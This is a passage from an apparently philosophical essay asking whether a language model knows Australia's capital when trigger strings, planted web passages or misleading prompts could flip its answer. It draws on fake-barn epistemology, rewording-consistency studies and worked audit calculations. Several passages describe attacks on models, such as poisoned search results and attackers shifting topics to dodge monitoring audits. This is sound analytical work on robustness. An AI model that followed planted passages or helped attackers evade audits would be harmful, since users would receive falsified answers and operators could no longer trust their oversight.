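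We also have to decide what counts as a single possibility. The probability of any particular string of 20 tokens might fall below the threshold, even on a service full of attackers who each write their own. It makes sense to add up the probabilities of all the inputs that would flip the answer. We have to do the same in the SARS example, because any particular patient with SARS might have been unlikely to come in that day.

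Other philosophers measure remoteness by abnormality. Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese use normality in their account of knowledge, and Martin Smith connects abnormality with the need for an explanation. We need no special explanation for why a particular lottery ticket won, but if a question about Australia arrived with 20 meaningless tokens attached, we would want to know who put them there. By this measure, a trigger string is usually remote.

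Sosa also came to rely on normal conditions. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, reads him as requiring that the believer's ability would not easily produce false beliefs under conditions that are normal for its use. For eyesight, these conditions exclude special lighting that nobody can detect. But Comesaña thinks Sosa may be willing to accept that we can't specify normal conditions without mentioning knowledge. If so, we can't use them to decide whether the model knows the capital, because we would first have to decide whether it can know things amid hostile text before we could decide whether hostile text is abnormal.

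The three measures often but not always agree. The table compares them in three invented settings. In each one, the model actually received the plain question.

| Setting | Amount of change | Probability | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private office that no attacker has reached | Remote | Remote | Remote |
| A test that randomly adds a trigger string to one conversation in a million | Close | Remote, unless the threshold is tiny | Close, because the random choice needs no special explanation |
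| A public service where attackers add working trigger strings to a third of conversations | Close | Close | Depends on whether "normal" means usual or free of interference |

The public service is the hardest case for the abnormality measure. If normal conditions are the usual ones, enough attacks will make hostile text normal. If they are the ones in which nothing interferes with the model, hostile text stays remote however common it becomes. An answer could then count as safe even if attackers had flipped it in the conversations just before and after. The façades raise the same problem, because papier-mâché barns need an explanation even in a district full of them. Anyone who thinks Henry's belief is unsafe needs a measure on which frequent deception can be a close possibility.

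### Whether a threshold turns safety into reliability

Vandenburgh turned to safety because he thought reliability was not enough for knowledge. But under the reworded threshold, an answer is unsafe if the model answers the question wrongly too often in a given setting, which sounds like a reliability test for one question in one setting.

He could reply that the narrower test still makes a difference. The Covid model might be very reliable across all the hospitals that use it but unsafe in the one with many SARS patients. A reliabilist can accept this, however, and say that reliability in the local conditions was always what mattered.

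His original wording does differ from ordinary accuracy, because it applies to one output at a time. Vandenburgh notes that when only 2 per cent of patients have a disease, any model that rarely diagnoses it will look reliable. Suppose a model diagnoses a random 2 per cent of patients with the disease. About 96 per cent of its verdicts will be correct, but only 2 per cent of the patients it diagnoses will be ill, so its positive diagnoses are unsafe. The version we need for flips loses this advantage, because it applies to all the model's answers to a question together. We could avoid the loss by requiring an answer to satisfy both versions.

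Another of Vandenburgh's examples is harder to explain with a threshold. A court knows that a bus caused a crash and that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. Vandenburgh says the court can't know from this that the company was responsible, because the figure has no direct bearing on this crash. A threshold gives the right result here, since a 20 per cent chance of error is too high. But suppose the company ran 99.99 per cent of the buses. The chance of error would be one in 10,000, which might well be below the threshold, and the court's belief would then count as safe even though its evidence was of the same kind. It seems a threshold can't fully explain why statistics of this sort don't give us knowledge.

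This matters less for the Canberra example. The court blames the company only because of a statistic, but the model answers "Canberra" because it learned the answer from texts about Australia. The rarity of attacks is a fact about the model's surroundings, much as the number of façades is a fact about Henry's, and isn't the basis for its answer. So a defender can use probability to decide which errors are close and separately require that the believer have the right kind of basis. This makes the theory less simple but preserves the argument that attacks are usually remote.

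### The attacker who does nothing

Now suppose an attacker has broken into a company's chat system. He has a trigger string that makes the model answer "Sydney", and he can add it to any question. He sees someone ask for the capital of Australia but doesn't add the string, and the model answers "Canberra".

Sosa's case of Kyle has much the same structure, because the jokester could have fooled him with red light but didn't. Does an adversary who could act but doesn't still defeat knowledge?

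Sosa's answer is a qualified no. He thinks knowledge is *apt* belief, which is belief that is true because the believer has exercised a competence. Kyle's eyes are good, the light is white, and the jokester has done nothing to affect what he sees, so his belief is apt. But Kyle lacks *reflective* knowledge, because he doesn't know that he knows. If Sosa is right, the model knows the capital despite the attacker, though an operator who couldn't tell whether the attacker had acted might not know that the model knows it.

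Comesaña supports this verdict with an example that Harry Frankfurt made famous in discussions of free will. Abe decides to raise his arm and does so. He doesn't know that a neuroscientist was ready to make him decide this if he had shown any sign of deciding otherwise. Abe could not have avoided raising his arm, but most philosophers who discuss such cases still hold him responsible, since the neuroscientist did nothing. Comesaña suggests that knowledge may likewise depend on what actually led to the belief. On his reading, Sosa has given up the claim that knowledge requires safety.

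The parallel with the idle attacker isn't exact. Abe's neuroscientist guarantees that Abe does the same thing either way, and Comesaña emphasises that the jokester likewise guarantees that Kyle believes the surface is red, whereas the attacker, had he acted, would have changed the model's belief from true to false. But our judgement about Abe seems to depend on the neuroscientist having taken no part in his decision, and the attacker took no part in the model's answer.

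Linda Zagzebski's version, which Comesaña also discusses, is closer to a trigger string. Jones is an expert wine taster, and someone called Black has put a device in her head that will make her judge a wine to be a 1994 Château Margaux if she is about to judge that it is anything else. She tastes a real 1994 Château Margaux, the device does nothing, and she identifies the wine in her usual way. Zagzebski and Comesaña agree that she knows what it is. The device would have taken over her judgement, as gibberish might disrupt a model's recall. The jokester would instead have given Kyle misleading evidence, which is more like what a planted passage does. Comesaña points out that it isn't clear which condition on knowledge the wine case refutes. If the device had acted, Jones's judgement would not have been based on what she tasted, so someone who requires safety only for beliefs with the same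 basis can agree that she knows.

Someone who thinks that knowledge requires safety can say that Kyle doesn't know, or she can agree with Grundmann that his belief is safe if we hold the lighting fixed. Carter and Cowan report in *Safety and Dream Scepticism in Sosa's Epistemology* that Sosa is often criticised for allowing unsafe knowledge, but they think this objection is much weaker than his critics have realised. One reply distinguishes the knowledge Kyle has from the reflective knowledge he lacks. Another is that if we could easily have been dreaming, many of our ordinary beliefs about what we see may be unsafe too, in which case requiring safety would mean that we lack knowledge we normally take for granted.

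It is also unclear whether Sosa can do without safety altogether. According to his principle about competence, using a competence in the appropriate conditions "would not then too easily have issued a false belief". Fernández (2010) argues in *Aptness and Safety* that Sosa connects aptness, safety and knowledge incoherently, and that Sosa's own principle doesn't permit his reply to an apparent counterexample. In our case, it is unclear whether an attacker with access to the system is part of the conditions in which the model answers. The conditions were perfect if only the text the model received counts, but not if the state of the chat system counts as well.

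If Sosa is right that Kyle knows, and the case carries over to language models, then the model knows the capital in the conversations attackers leave alone, even on a service where they flip half of the answers. If Kyle doesn't know, a single attacker who never interferes with a conversation could still defeat the model's knowledge of every answer he might easily have flipped, and locking him out would restore that knowledge.

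Even the stricter verdict depends on what the attacker was inclined to do. Sosa stipulates that the jokester might as easily have shown Kyle the misleading display. Similarly, an attacker who tossed a coin before sparing the question about Australia might as easily have attacked it, and that possibility could count as close on all three measures. An intruder who only wanted credit card numbers could also have made the model say "Sydney", but he had no reason to, and would have done so only if he had wanted something different. To judge whether the model's answer was safe, we would therefore need to know what the intruder was trying to do, as well as that he broke in.

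## Judge a deployment by what its inputs contain

Because the same model can give a safe answer in one place and an unsafe one in another, we have to examine the place as well as the model. To decide whether adversarial inputs defeat a model's knowledge of Australia's capital in a particular deployment, we need to ask:

1. Does the model still answer "Canberra" when someone rewords the question harmlessly?
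2. Who can put text into the model's context?
3. How often does the context contain text that could mislead the model about this question?
4. How often does such text flip the answer?
5. How many flips can we allow, and in which conversations should we count them?

Tests and records can help with most of these. Deciding how many flips to allow and where to count them is partly philosophical, and the choice can reverse the verdict.

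### Reword the question first

If a harmless rewording makes the model answer "Sydney", its answer to the original wording was unsafe, even if nobody would ever have tried to mislead it. The model could easily have received the reworded question, just as it could easily have received one with a typing mistake.

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, ran a test of this kind on several early models. They asked for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, drawn equally from lists for Portland (Oregon), France, Japan and Ethiopia. They worded the request for each person in 32 ways, using every combination of five small changes, such as replacing "date" with "day" or leaving the first letter in lower case. They also reduced the randomness in the models' output as far as they could, so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

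The July 2023 GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4 per cent of the time. When all 32 versions produced the same date, it was right 90.8 per cent of the time. Models were more consistent about famous people, so some of this improvement probably comes from leaving out the obscure ones.

Jacomy and Borra count whatever a model asserts as a belief, and say that a model whose answers vary with the wording is right only by luck. If its answers agree perfectly, they think we can reasonably rule luck out. GPT-4 gave Steve Jobs's birth date as 24 February 1955 all 32 times, so on their view it knew the date.

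The claim about varying answers is the more convincing of the two. Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, gave the same birth date all 32 times for each of 20 people, but only one of those dates was right, and it would be odd to say that it knew that one. Its consistency shows that the wording didn't affect its answer, but not that the person's actual birth date did. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Consistency was a better sign of correctness in more advanced models. Rewording can therefore reveal when a model is right only because of how the question was phrased, but a model that answers consistently may still be right by luck.

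Larger models tend to be more consistent, according to *RoParQ* (2025), but are still sometimes inconsistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions. A language model reworded the questions, and automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning. Human reviewers judged that 92 to 98 per cent of about 1,250 pairs of questions asked exactly the same thing. Rewording usually changed a model's average score by no more than 5 percentage points, partly because new correct answers offset new mistakes. But on up to 23 per cent of individual questions, the mark for the original wording differed from the most common mark across all the wordings.

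The abstract describes this as models alternating between correct and incorrect answers, which overstates the problem for factual questions, because graders could also mark an answer as not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's mark changed for 21.8 per cent of the questions. But the model answered only 9.1 per cent correctly in their original wording and 6.8 per cent by majority, so at most 15.9 per cent can have changed to or from a correct answer. The remaining changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, neither of which is knowledge.

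Faghih and colleagues also propose a strict score, which counts a question only if the model answers every wording correctly. This is close to what safety requires. They treat a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it inconsistently. The information may well be stored in the model, but a safety condition is supposed to exclude correct answers that depend on a lucky wording.

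*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures for a more recent model. The researchers trained small models to reword questions so that the meaning stays the same but the answers come out wrong. GPT-5 correctly answered 9,912 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, in their original wording. It failed on 7 to 8 per cent of these when given a single rewording, and on 13 to 18 per cent when given five chances to fail. The rewordings look harmless, but the rewriting models were rewarded for causing errors, so these rates are probably higher than ordinary users would produce. If a rewording changes an answer, we still need to ask whether a real user would have put the question that way.

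Average rates are a poor guide to the Canberra question, because its answer is much better known than most of the facts in these tests. It is better to test the question itself, in wordings taken from real conversations. The tester should also repeat the plain question many times to see how much the answer varies by chance. If the model answers "Canberra" every time, any remaining threat to its knowledge comes from what else might be in the context.

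### Find out who can write to the context

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that it is incomplete to ask only whether a model is robust. On their definition, a *target* is robust to a *modifier* if the target stays sufficiently stable when the modifier changes. We must also state the *domain*, the range of changes that count, and the *tolerance*, how far the target may move. In our example, the target could be the answer "Canberra" and the modifier the text around the question. A model might easily be robust to users' typing errors but not to everything an expert could write in a week.

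A deployment's domain depends largely on whose text reaches the model. The deployment might be a closed tool, an open chat or a system that reads the web.

A closed tool answers only staff and consults only documents the company has checked, so a member of staff or an intruder would have to put hostile text there. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed reported attacks on machine-learning systems, such as spam filters and face recognition. They judge that purely internal models are less likely targets, and point out that someone with enough access to attack one often has an easier way to do the same damage. For instance, anyone who could secretly alter a patient's scan could more easily alter the medical record. An intruder who could insert a trigger string into the closed tool could perhaps just replace "Canberra"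 with "Sydney" on the screen, which would deceive the user without affecting what the model knows.

A tool that seems closed is worth checking. If it summarises incoming email, strangers can write to its context even though only staff can log in.

In an open chat, hostile text normally appears only in the attacker's own conversation. It may make the model tell the attacker that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but that doesn't affect other users' answers. An honest user is exposed only if she pastes in text from a stranger or the service carries text from one conversation into another. So we can learn less about the reliability of her answer from the number of attackers on an open service than we might expect.

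When a system reads the web, people who have never used it can put text into its context. A passage they plant may also work for longer than a trigger string. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model regularly, perhaps every quarter, so that attacks designed for the old version stop working. This could help against gibberish that exploits the details of one model, but a forged news report about Australia's new capital doesn't depend on such details and might mislead the new version just as well.

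Even where attackers can reach a model, laboratory results may exaggerate their chances of success. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time when the attacker knew everything about the system, but 33 per cent of the time or less under realistic conditions, when the attacker's knowledge was imperfect. We can't infer the rate for planted passages from those experiments. To judge a deployment, we need to measure how often hostile text succeeds there against the question we are asking.

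### Two worked cases

Suppose that an open chat has no access to the web. One in 10,000 of the inputs that ask for Australia's capital contains hostile text, and 60 per cent of that text flips the answer. The share of answers flipped is:

> 0.0001 × 0.6 = 0.00006, or 0.006 per cent

A second service searches the web before it answers. When someone asks for Australia's capital, 30 per cent of its searches return a planted passage, and the model follows that passage 40 per cent of the time. The share is now:

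> 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 per cent

In each case, the conversation we are judging contained no hostile text, and the model correctly answered "Canberra". If we tolerate a false answer in 1 per cent of conversations, the open chat's answer is safe but the web service's is not. This assumes that ordinary mistakes add almost nothing to either rate, which is why the rewording test comes first.

The 1 per cent figure needs some defence. Freiesleben and Grote say that the right tolerance depends on the application, and that it should be lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. This is sensible advice about when to use a model, but if we set the tolerance for knowledge by application too, a model could know Australia's capital when a tourist asks and not know it when a diplomat does, just because a mistake would have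 worse consequences for the diplomat. Some philosophers accept that knowledge depends on the stakes in this way. Anyone who finds that implausible should keep the tolerance for knowledge the same for both users, and let the diplomat demand more than knowledge before she relies on the answer.

A stricter condition allows no close errors. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology* explains it with an image from Timothy Williamson. Someone walking at the edge of a cliff is in danger even if she doesn't fall, while someone well away from the edge is safe. For flips, this means a true answer is unsafe if any false answer to the question was close.

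The web service fails this condition, since about one answer in eight is wrong. For the open chat, safety depends on where the hostile text comes from as well as on the error rate. Suppose that it all comes from hobbyists tricking the model in their own conversations. An honest user who typed a plain question was never in danger of getting a wrong answer, so the model's answer to her is safe. Now suppose that the text comes from a malicious browser extension, which adds a trigger string to one question in 10,000 at random. As in Pritchard's lottery, the error was a close possibility for every user of the extension, so the answer was unsafe. The error rate is 0.006 per cent in both cases, so both fall within a 1 per cent tolerance.

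In Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, the two sides of this disagreement have chosen different targets. Someone who tolerates 1 per cent is asking whether the share of correct answers stays stable when the mixture of inputs changes, while someone who allows no close error is asking whether this one answer stays true under every input that could easily have arrived. They can therefore agree about all the facts of the deployment and still disagree about whether the model knows the capital.

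### Decide which conversations to count

The 12 per cent figure applies only to questions about Australia's capital. If these make up one in 1,000 of the web service's queries, and nobody has planted passages on other topics, the share of all its answers that hostile text flips is:

> 0.12 × 0.001 = 0.00012, or 0.012 per cent

This is far below 1 per cent. Nothing about the model, the search system or the forged pages has changed, but by including more conversations we have turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. We could also include fewer:

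| Conversations counted | Share of answers flipped |
|---|---|
| All the service's queries | 0.012% |
| Questions about Australia's capital | 12% |
| Questions about Australia's capital where the search returns a planted passage | 40% |
| Questions about Australia's capital where the search returns none | 0% |

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A rate is always a rate among some group of cases, and one case belongs to many groups. The rate of façades around Henry also depends on the area. It is zero in the field he is looking at, very high in the district known as fake-barn country, and perhaps low in the county and negligible in the nation. To say that Henry could easily have been wrong, we have to choose an area, and the story doesn't specify which.

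This is one reason to take seriously Gendler and Hawthorne's doubts about whether the barn case has a stable verdict. Perhaps we deny that Henry knows only because the story draws our attention to the district. Vandenburgh faces a similar difficulty. He regards the patient a Covid model diagnoses as drawn from a "local probability distribution", but he doesn't say how local it should be. It could cover the ward, the hospital or the city, and SARS may be common in one and rare in another.

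Some of these choices are easier for language models. Method-based safety keeps the question fixed, so the natural choice is to count all the searches that this question could easily have led to, which gives a rate of 12 per cent. The rate for all the service's queries is the wrong one to use because most of those queries are about other subjects, and the absence of forged pages about the boiling point of water makes no difference to the model's answer about Australia. We also can't count only the searches that return no planted passage, because that would be like judging the clock that keeps time for one minute a day only by that minute.

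Judging a deployment by what its inputs contain still leaves room for dispute over which questions to count. Suppose that half of the questions about Australia's capital are in English and half in French. Planted passages turn up in 2 per cent of the English searches and 58 per cent of the French ones, because most of them are in French, so the overall figure is still 30 per cent. If the model follows 40 per cent of these passages in both languages, they change 0.8 per cent of the English answers and 23.2 per cent of the French ones. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, an answer to an English question is safe if we count only English questions, and unsafe if we count questions in both languages.

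The right count may depend on the user. A woman who speaks no French could not easily have asked in French, so the French searches seem irrelevant to her answer. They are relevant for a bilingual user in Montreal, who might have used either language. The date raises a similar problem. If someone planted the pages on Monday and the search company removed them on Friday, we can't tell from the search records how far into the following week the danger remains close.

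Calculating the rate for every reasonably defensible boundary shows whether the choice of boundary matters. If all the rates fall on the same side of the tolerance, it doesn't, and we can give a verdict. In the original web case, every plausible group of questions about Australia's capital might give a rate well above 1 per cent. If the rates fall on both sides, as they do for the English question, we need a further reason to prefer one boundary. Without one, we should conclude that the case has no definite answer, and Gendler and Hawthorne's suspicion would be correct for that case.

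The overall rate is still useful for other decisions. Raff and colleagues use such a rate to work out when a company should replace its model with a hardened version, which resists attacks but makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that all errors are equally bad, and they at first leave out the cost of training. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, the hardened version is worth using only if it is more than 94.05 per cent accurate.

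By the same reasoning, hardening a 95 per cent accurate model for the web service, where the overall flip rate is 0.012 per cent, should lower accuracy by no more than about 0.011 percentage points. A manager might reasonably decide against hardening, even if the model doesn't know the capital of Australia, because the calculation averages over all topics and the model is in trouble on only that one. Raff and colleagues also warn that an error caused by an attacker can do far more harm than an ordinary one, which would strengthen the case for hardening.

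### Measure the rates, and expect them to change

In real deployments, someone has to measure how much hostile text there is. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of a system's outputs, which puts a probable upper limit on the share that attackers have affected. If hostile text flipped 1 per cent of answers, a random sample of 300 would contain no flips only about 5 per cent of the time, so auditors who find none can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than the open chat's 0.006 per cent, they would need to check about 50,000 answers and find no flips.

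Auditors can miss a problem confined to one topic if they sample from all of a service's traffic. Suppose that one query in 1,000 on a web service concerns Australia's capital, and that hostile text is flipping 12 per cent of the answers on that topic. If auditors check 300 answers from the whole service, the chance that they find no flips is about 96 per cent. To detect the problem, they would have to sample questions about the capital separately.

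Auditors can also make the opposite mistake, by generalizing from questions they chose because they knew someone had planted false stories about the topic. A high failure rate on such questions shows that the model is at risk of error on those topics. It doesn't show how often the service as a whole goes wrong, and it is almost no evidence about a question that nobody has tried to corrupt.

An audit of a system that reads the web should record how often the search returns false passages and how often the model follows them. A better search system would reduce the first rate, and a more sceptical model would reduce the second. To judge safety, the auditors don't need to establish who wrote a false passage or why, because a page that mistakenly names Sydney as Australia's capital can change the model's answer as easily as a forgery can.

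If flips are too rare to find by random checking, the auditors could try estimating how often they occur with the sampling methods that Wu and Hilton tested. But the estimate holds only for a stated distribution of inputs. If that distribution describes how people normally write, the estimate measures how often flips happen by accident, not how often an attacker will cause them.

An attacker can also respond to the audit. Freiesleben and Grote call an environment adversarial if it adapts strategically to a model in ways that harm the model's performance. If auditors test questions about capital cities every month, the attacker may switch to questions about rivers. If the model learns to reject one style of forged page, he may copy the style of a government website. A rate measured in September may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in October, even if the auditors made no mistakes.

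This is a problem for the auditors' estimate more than for the answer the model has already given. Safety depends on what could easily have happened when the model answered "Canberra". If nobody had planted a passage by then and nobody was about to, an attack that begins a month later doesn't make the earlier answer unsafe, but it does mean the operator can't keep citing an old audit as evidence that the model's new answers are safe.

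The operator can prepare for this by working out how much the rates would have to change to alter the verdict. In the open chat, even hostile text that always succeeded would flip only 0.01 per cent of answers. With the success rate at 60 per cent, the share of hostile inputs would have to rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 60 before flips reached 1 per cent. A moderately clever attacker won't change that verdict, but one who found a way to send text into many other people's conversations could. To reach the 1 per cent tolerance in the web service, the operator would have to cut the share of searches that return a planted passage from 30 to 2.5 per cent, or train the model to follow such passages about 3 per cent of the time instead of 40.

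## Check how far the verdict rests on the fake-barn judgement

Someone could accept every figure in the web service example, agree that the model could easily have answered "Sydney", and still say that it knew the capital. Being unsafe rules out knowledge only if knowledge requires safety, and the barn case is one of the main reasons for thinking that luck in a believer's surroundings matters to whether they know. If Henry knows that he is looking at a barn, comparing the model with him can't show that the model lacks knowledge.

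### Why philosophers disagree about the driver

Goldman denied Henry knowledge because he can't tell the barn from the nearby façades. Pritchard reaches the same verdict from a more general theory, *anti-luck virtue epistemology*, which sets two separate conditions on knowledge. The belief must be true because of the believer's ability, and it must be safe. According to García Rodríguez, Pritchard accepts that Henry's belief is an achievement of his eyesight, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because a façade could easily have fooled him. Pritchard has more recently put the objection in terms of risk, arguing that it would be strange if someone could know something while running a high risk of being wrong.

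Sosa thinks the first condition is enough, as his verdict on Kyle suggests. He compares believing to archery. An archer's shot can hit the target because of her skill even if worse conditions could easily have spoiled it. Henry's belief is apt in the same way, since good eyesight and a real barn produced it. But Sosa thinks Henry lacks something better, which Sosa calls knowing full well, because Henry hasn't competently judged that he can trust his eyes there.

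Defenders of Henry can point out that luck often puts people in a position to know things. Suppose a woman glances out of her window just as a deer crosses the garden. She was lucky to be looking, but she surely knows that she saw a deer. Pritchard's side has a good answer. If she had looked a minute later, she would have seen an empty lawn and formed no false belief, whereas Henry would have seen a façade and taken it for a barn. Both sides accept this difference, but they disagree about whether it can stop a belief produced by good eyesight from being knowledge.

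Philosophers disagree about whether Henry knows, so calling his ignorance obvious doesn't settle the matter. García Rodríguez lists several who think Henry knows, including William Lycan and John Turri, and places Sosa on both sides because Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge.

### What people say about Gerald

Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, tested whether the general public shares the usual verdict. They recruited 234 people on the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York parks. Each person read about Gerald, who is driving through the countryside and pointing things out to his son. A tornado has destroyed most of the local buildings, and the townspeople have put up house façades to keep tourists coming. Gerald points at a real house and says it is a house. He has already come across many façades in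 one version of the story and none in the other.

Some participants then rated whether Gerald knew he had seen a house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). Others rated whether he knew he had seen a cow, a plain case of knowledge because there were no fake cows. The researchers kept only the 169 people who correctly answered that Gerald thought he saw the object and did see it. When he had encountered no façades, the average rating was 4.11 for the house and 5.05 for the cow. When he had encountered many, the averages were 4.51 and 5.19, a difference that was not statistically significant.

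People were therefore somewhat less willing to credit Gerald with knowledge of the house, but on average they still leaned towards saying that he knew. However, the ratings for the house were so spread out that many people must have chosen numbers near the ends of the scale, so the average doesn't represent a typical participant's view.

Older people were less likely to say that Gerald knew he had seen a house (a correlation of −0.32). Participants over 30 rated the house case 3.64 on average and the cow case 5.34, while younger participants rated both about 4.9. Colaço and colleagues suggested that older people might be more averse to risk, or might more often have thought they knew something and been wrong.

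The age difference did not reappear in a later study. In *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021) gave the version with many façades to American online workers. Of the 348 who passed the comprehension questions, 65.8 per cent said that Gerald knew he had seen a real house, and the figure was the same above and below the median age of 35. Participants' willingness to take risks didn't predict their answers either. Women attributed knowledge more often than men (72.2 per cent against 59.8), a difference the researchers could not explain.

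They also tested whether ordinary readers disagree with philosophers because they imagine the scene differently. Some participants saw a picture of the scene beside the text. The picture raised the share who passed the last comprehension question from 75.6 to 91.4 per cent, but did not significantly change how many thought that Gerald knew.

A much larger experiment gives more support to the philosophers who deny that Gerald has knowledge. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, collected answers in 19 countries and regions and analysed those of 4,826 people (the abstract gives 4,724). Besides Gerald's story, they used one about Darrel, who correctly identifies a squirrel among nearly identical animals of another species, and one about Emma, who picks out a real diamond among convincing fakes. Each story also had a version without the fakes and a version in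 which the person mistook a fake for the real thing. The table shows the percentage of answers in which participants credited the person with knowledge.

| Story | Real thing, no fakes mentioned | Real thing among fakes | Fake mistaken for the real thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald's house | 63 | 50 | 20 |
| Darrel's squirrel | 71 | 60 | 23 |
| Emma's diamond | 35 | 18 | 10 |

In all three stories, nearby fakes made people less willing to attribute knowledge. An earlier experiment with the squirrel story, in *Knowledge and Luck* (Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw, 2015), found no significant difference, but it compared only 98 people, which may have been too few to detect an effect of this size. But the effect for Gerald is modest. Adding façades lowered the figure by 13 points, and having him actually look at one lowered it by another 30. Emma's case is closer to ignorance than to knowledge,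 so the verdict depends partly on the story. The results also exclude almost half of the people who took the survey, mainly for getting at least one comprehension question wrong.

*Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases* (2017) reports that some philosophers expected people to be much more inclined to deny knowledge if the driver had already misidentified several fakes. The results for Gerald don't support this, since he had already come across many façades both in the version that averaged 4.51 and in the one where about two thirds of people said he knew. Colaço and colleagues suspect it matters more whether the story says that the barn is the only real one in the area. An earlier experiment by another researcher included that detail, and most people denied that the driver knew if they had just read a clear case of knowledge or of ignorance. Perhaps people become reluctant to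 say he knew when a story makes it plain that he was right by sheer luck.

### What these answers can and cannot show

The surveys make it hard to treat Henry's ignorance as a fact that any theory of knowledge has to fit. If about half of the people who understand Gerald's story think he knows, anyone who says he doesn't needs an argument. The split is also consistent with Gendler and Hawthorne's suspicion that the concept of knowledge yields no stable answer here.

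But survey answers can't show that the driver knows, and Colaço and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether he does. People may answer quickly or use "know" loosely to mean "be sure". Even when the story had no façades, over a third of the answers in the large experiment were that Gerald didn't know he had seen a house, so some participants apparently applied a strict standard unrelated to fakes.

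Other participants may have attributed knowledge too readily. Bergenholtz and colleagues also asked some participants whether Gerald knew that he had seen more than one real house. Of the 145 who had said that he knew he saw a house, 41.4 per cent said yes to this as well. The researchers suggest that these people may think that seeming to know is enough for knowing, or that they may have answered from Gerald's point of view. If so, their answers are weak evidence about whether façades defeat knowledge. But a reader could also reasonably suppose that Gerald had passed other real houses and knew it, because he had been driving through the countryside before he reached the damaged area.

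None of these experiments tested judgements about machines. The low figures for Emma's diamond, even without fakes, suggest that people's judgements depend on how expert they think someone is as well as on the surroundings. If we replaced Gerald with a chatbot, many people might deny that it knew anything, and their answers would reflect their opinion of chatbots more than any view about whether nearby errors prevent knowledge.

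### What the driver and the model can tell apart

García Rodríguez thinks that philosophers disagree because they have different abilities in mind. He imagines Diego, an art student who can tell paintings by Velázquez from those by Goya and Murillo. This ability gets him onto a postgraduate course, but he fails to get a job at the Prado because he can't tell Velázquez's paintings from careful imitations by minor artists in the master's workshop. We can praise his performance on the first test and fail him on the second without contradiction.

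Henry likewise can tell barns from cows, tractors and silos, but not from barn façades. García Rodríguez concludes that Henry has *limited knowledge*, meaning that he knows the thing ahead is a barn rather than a tractor, but not that it is a barn rather than a façade. People disagree about whether Henry knows because some are thinking of the ability he has and others of the one he lacks.

This explains the disagreement well, but it may not resolve it. García Rodríguez holds that a success comes from an ability only if exercising that ability would not easily have failed. He thinks Henry's belief meets this condition, because Henry could still tell barns from tractors in the close worlds where a façade stands ahead. But in those worlds Henry would look at the façade and falsely believe that it was a barn. His ability seems robust only if we leave out the objects that would defeat it. Leaving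 them out is less arbitrary than judging a clock by the one minute a day when it is right, since we can describe Henry's ability without mentioning when he is right. But Pritchard would still want to know why the façades don't count.

García Rodríguez also compares Henry to a basketball player who reliably scores two-point shots but not three-point ones. But the player can see which side of the line she is on, whereas Henry doesn't know that he has driven out of range. Oddly, Henry may also be able to deduce from "that is a barn" that it isn't a façade, and so come to know by inference something he can't see, a result García Rodríguez accepts.

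The proposal does give us a useful way to assess a model, which is to ask what possibilities it can tell apart. A model that correctly names both Australia's capital and its largest city can tell those two questions apart. If it also reads the web, it may be able to tell a page about Australia's capital from one about Australian rugby, but not a true page about the capital from a good forgery. If such a model reads a true page and answers "Canberra", then on García Rodríguez's view its knowledge of the capital is limited in much the same way as Henry's knowledge of the barn. A user who needs to rule out a forgery shouldn't rely on it, though it would be odd to tell her that the model has no idea what the capital is.

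Trigger strings don't fit this picture so neatly, because a model that gibberish disrupts hasn't failed to tell two similar things apart.

### If the driver knows

If Henry knows, planted passages the model hasn't read don't defeat its knowledge by making its answer unsafe, even on the web service where searches often return such passages. In the conversation we are judging, the model found a true page and took the right answer from it, much as Henry saw a real barn. Harman's verdict about Donald's unopened letters would still need a reply, because Harman appealed to evidence the believer had missed, not to how easily the believer could have been wrong.

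It matters that the model read a true page. Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw distinguish stories in which someone sees the thing that makes her belief true from stories in which she sees a convincing fake. Suppose a forger who wants to spread a false answer wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital, so he invents a news report that the government has moved from there to Canberra. A model that believes the report will give the right answer, but only because the forger's mistake cancelled out his lie. This is intervening luck, as with the stopped clock, so even if Henry knows, it doesn't follow that the model does.

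If Henry knows that he is seeing a barn, then misleading prompts that nobody sent don't defeat the model's knowledge either, provided that its answer came from its competence. There is good reason to think it did when the question was plain. A model that gives way to insistent users may be trying to please them, but a user who only asks "What is the capital of Australia?" hasn't revealed which answer would please her. If she had instead asked "Canberra is the capital, isn't it?" and the model would also have said yes to the same question about Sydney, its "yes" would show agreeableness, and Sosa would have no more reason than Pritchard to call it knowledge.

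If Henry doesn't know, the verdict on planted passages and misleading prompts depends on the particular deployment.

### Competence in normal conditions

Trigger strings need a separate answer because gibberish that disrupts a model's recall interferes with the competence itself, whereas façades mislead Henry without impairing his eyesight. A critic could therefore accept that Henry knows and still say that an ability so easily disrupted was never a competence.

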